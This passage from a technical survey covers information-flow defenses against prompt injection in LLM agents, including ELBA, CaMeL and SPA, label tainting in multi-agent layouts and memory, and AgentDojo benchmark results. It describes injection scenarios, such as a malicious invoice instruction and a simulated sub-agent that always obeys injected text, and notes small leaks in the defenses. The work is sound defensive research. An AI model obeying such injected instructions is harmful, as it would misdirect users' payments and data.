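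In a similar example, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat the second change as permitted too. But by their own rule, Priya still influences the context when the agent reads Marco's document, so the second change needs a separate branch. If a single action needs both documents, reordering or splitting the work won't make it permissible. They define this kind of planning for a formal model and leave open whether language models can do it well.

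### Sub-agents with tools

A quarantined model without tools can work only on data that something else has fetched. This is awkward when one source leads to another, as when a chat message links to a page that names a document. The planner then has to either specify every step in advance or learn something about each intermediate result. A sub-agent with tools can fetch each source itself.

Zhou and colleagues make this possible with an approach they call language-based agent control. In their system, ELBA, an agent writes a Haskell program in which the tools are functions. Before running the program, ELBA checks its type, which limits the effects it can have. A program that tries to write to a file through a forbidden function fails the check, and the model gets the error message and tries again.

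The program can also start a sub-agent, which receives only two strings, its instructions and its data. The sub-agent writes its own program under the same or stricter restrictions. ELBA has no ordinary agent loop, so an agent that needs to read a result before deciding what to do next passes the result to a sub-agent.

LIO tracks the labels while these programs run. If a sub-agent inside toLabeled fetches a web page, its current label records the website's influence. LIO then blocks any tool call that requires more trust than the label allows, but the sub-agent can still use its other tools.

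For example, an agent can have a sub-agent read some messages and draft a reply. The sub-agent returns the draft sealed. The agent doesn't read it, so its own label doesn't change. It passes the draft to a sending tool that accepts sealed messages and checks the recipient and the draft's label.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the programming language guarantees for programs that pass the type check still holds when those programs call agents. The proof holds whatever the model writes, even if it follows an injection, but it depends on the developer having written the right policy.

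### ELBA and CaMeL in Slack

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA and CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack environment, where labels had reduced the basic planner's performance the most. The table shows how many of the 21 tasks each system completed when no attacker was present.

| Model | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, policies | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
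| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

Without policies, ELBA and CaMeL did about equally well, completing 64 and 61 tasks across the four models. With policies on, ELBA completed 37 and CaMeL 20. ELBA's advantage therefore comes mostly from losing fewer tasks when policies are on.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the sub-agents, because the two systems enforced different policies. ELBA's policy lowers an agent's privileges to those of the source it has just read, while CaMeL uses its own rules for each tool. The sample is also small, and at least one of the 95% intervals for the difference includes zero. Runs with attacks showed clearer differences, but they reused the same 21 tasks. ELBA's 44% is also not clearly better than the results from hidden variables. FIDES, which uses them, completed 54% of the Slack tasks with the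 older model o1, though under a third set of policies.

None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against either system, even without policies, because the models ignored the injected instructions. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a sub-agent that always obeys them. Whenever a sub-agent's data contained the attack's marker, the program deleted the real instructions and gave the sub-agent only the data. Without policies, 16% to 42% of these injections succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 2,940 did, although AgentDojo counted 29 as successes because an agent had opened a fixed web address. The researchers checked those 29 by hand and found no violation. The policies also reduced the share of tasks completed in this test from 67–76% to 40–48%.

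ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it needs another model call each time it looks at new data. The models rarely had trouble writing valid Haskell, and only 7 of 2,688 runs ended because a model kept failing the type check.

### How a hub becomes tainted

Some systems use a fixed team of agents instead of disposable ones, and the links between the agents determine where labels spread. Suppose Alex has a mail agent, a report agent and a payments agent, each of which keeps the labels of all the data it reads. The mail agent reads a stranger's email, the report agent summarises it, and the payments agent pays an invoice using details from Alex. In one layout, the mail agent can contact the report agent directly. In the other, the payments agent is a hub that relays all messages between those two.

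| Step | Label with a direct link | Label with the hub |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The mail agent reads the email | U | U |
| 2. The email travels to the report agent | payments agent stays T | payments agent becomes U |
| 3. The report agent writes the summary | U | U |
| 4. The payments agent pays the invoice | T | U |

The payment uses nothing from the email, but the hub had the email in its context when it passed the payment on. If the payments agent had paid the invoice before forwarding the email, the payment would have been trusted in both layouts.

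### Simulating different layouts

Gregory and colleagues simulated this effect for larger teams. They represent a task as a graph of up to 20 tool calls, with an arrow wherever one call needs another's output. The arrows are random, with roughly as many arrows as calls, and each call goes to a random agent. Some calls introduce a sensitive label. An agent joins its own label with every label it meets, including those on data it only forwards, and nothing ever lowers a label. The measure of damage is

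utility loss = tool calls that introduce or run under a sensitive label / all tool calls

In the example above, the loss is 2/3 with the direct link and 3/3 with the hub. Gregory and colleagues average over different valid orders of the calls. The payment can come first, second or last, and the hub taints it only if it comes last. On average, the hub therefore adds 1/9, or 11 percentage points, to the loss.

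They call a layout's difference from the ideal its excess loss. The ideal layout links two agents directly if one needs the other's output, and has no other links. They compared it with a mesh (which links every pair of agents), a ring, a star with an extra orchestrator in the middle, a hierarchy with two managers and a supervisor, and five random networks. The main experiment used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each, five working agents and 10 million simulated runs per layout.

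With four sensitive calls, loss exceeded the ideal by about 5 percentage points in the star, 4 in the hierarchy and 3 in the ring. The mesh matched the ideal. The star's orchestrator makes no tool calls itself, so its taint adds loss only when the orchestrator passes data between agents that would otherwise have stayed clean.

Labels generally spread less in layouts with denser links. The Spearman correlation between density and loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean the two rankings are exactly reversed. Loss was also higher when messages had to pass through more agents on average. Both correlations come from only nine layouts. In a separate test with one sensitive call, the excess loss increased with task size.

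Going from 5 to 20 agents reduced the loss, because each additional context keeps some calls away from the taint. But a mesh of 5 agents has 10 links and a mesh of 20 has 190, and a security system has to monitor all of them. Gregory and colleagues suggest sparser random networks as a compromise and point to one type with 70% fewer links than a mesh on average. However, the five-agent network of this type in their main experiment happened to have 7 of the 10 possible links, only 30% fewer than a mesh, so its low loss is weak evidence that sparse networks work well.

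Giving the sensitive calls to a few specialised agents reduced the loss in every layout. The loss fell less in layouts that lacked some direct links than in the ideal layout, so their excess loss rose.

No layout removed the loss, partly because the measure counts calls that introduce a sensitive label as lost. If 4 of 20 calls do this, the loss cannot fall below 20%. Calls that need sensitive results add to the loss, as do unrelated calls that an agent makes after it becomes tainted.

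These percentages don't measure how many tasks would fail. Gregory and colleagues ran no language model, and they counted a call as lost even if a policy would allow it. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, the basic planner read untrusted reviews, yet policies blocked almost nothing. Conversely, a task can fail because the program blocks one call out of 20. Real teams also group tools by purpose instead of assigning them at random.

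### Forwarding data without reading it

The hub becomes tainted because the simulation treats forwarding data as reading it. An agent can forward a sealed value without changing its own label, as ELBA's agent does with the drafted reply. In the three-agent example, the payments agent could pass on the email under a variable name and still pay the invoice. A star whose hub works this way should spread labels much less than the simulated one, but Gregory and colleagues did not test it.

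Sealed values must keep their labels when one agent passes them to another, and the receiving agent must not treat them as instructions. A CaMeL planner trusts the request it receives, so if one CaMeL agent copied text from an email into its request to another, the second planner would handle that text as if the user had written it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) prevents this by giving agents two channels. One carries trusted instructions, and the other carries variables containing tool data, along with a record of their sources and permitted uses. Each agent can then check its own tool calls, and together these checks enforce the policy across all the agents.

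### Notes that outlast a request

Starting a new conversation is the simplest way to clear a context label, but it stops working once the agent has a memory. Suppose Alex's agent reads a stranger's email on Monday and later saves a note that Nadia prefers to meet on Fridays. The agent wrote the note in an untrusted context, so the note gets the label U, even if Alex mentioned Nadia's preference. If the agent loads all its notes at the start of each session, Tuesday's session is untrusted before Alex types anything, and so is every later session until someone deletes or endorses the note.

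*SPA* avoids this by letting the planner choose stored results without reading them. After each successful request, the program saves every result in three parts:

- the value itself, which no planner sees
- its confidentiality and integrity labels
- a description with the data's format, the purpose of the step that produced it, what the result means and which request it came from

The planner writes each stored result's purpose and meaning before any tool runs, so these descriptions contain no text from the result. When a new request arrives, the planner sees the descriptions before it writes its plan. If it needs a stored result, it adds a step to retrieve the value, which comes back with its old labels.

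In an example from *SPA*, a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice from the day before. The planner receives a description showing that a stored invoice exists, but it doesn't receive the instruction. Its plan uses the untrusted account number to make a payment, so the checker rejects the plan. An unrelated payment on Tuesday would still go through. But the checker would also reject payment of a genuine invoice, because *SPA* has no way to endorse the invoice.

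Even the descriptions can reveal a little. The program stores results only if a request succeeds, so Tuesday's planner can tell from the list whether Monday's request succeeded. An attacker who can make a tool fail may therefore slightly influence the next plan.

### Testing the stored labels

AgentDojo clears the agent's state after every task, so it can't test memory. *SPA* turns AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests. In one, the user first asks about a networking event in the calendar and then for the email addresses of the people invited. The table shows results with gpt-5.4-nano.

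| What the planner sees of stored results | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attacker (%) | Attacks succeeding (%) | Available results retrieved when needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and values | off | 65.9 | 0.6 | 92.9 |
| Descriptions only | off | 62.5 | 0.3 | 95.4 |
| Descriptions only | on | 35.3 | 0.2 | 89.9 |

Hiding the values lowered completion by only 3.4 points, so descriptions are usually enough for the planner to find what it needs. But showing the values raised completion from 56% to 81% in banking and lowered it from 70% to 50% in travel, which has only 20 tasks. The retrieval rates exclude cases where an earlier request failed to store the result. Counting those as misses lowers the rate with label checks on from 89.9% to 73.4%.

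The label checks lowered the score by 27 points and rejected about 45% of runs. They had lowered it by 24 points on the original single-request tasks, so splitting the tasks into several requests did not reduce the loss. Splitting could hardly have helped, because the researchers made later requests in every conversation depend on earlier results. The test therefore doesn't cover unrelated requests, where splitting should help most.

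It is also a weak test of security. With label checks on, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, or about two of 949, and AgentDojo counted two attacks as successes even though the checker had rejected the plan. More importantly, the attacks were written for single requests, not to stay in memory and take effect later. Few succeeded even when the planner could read the stored values, so the test shows little about how much protection hiding them provides.
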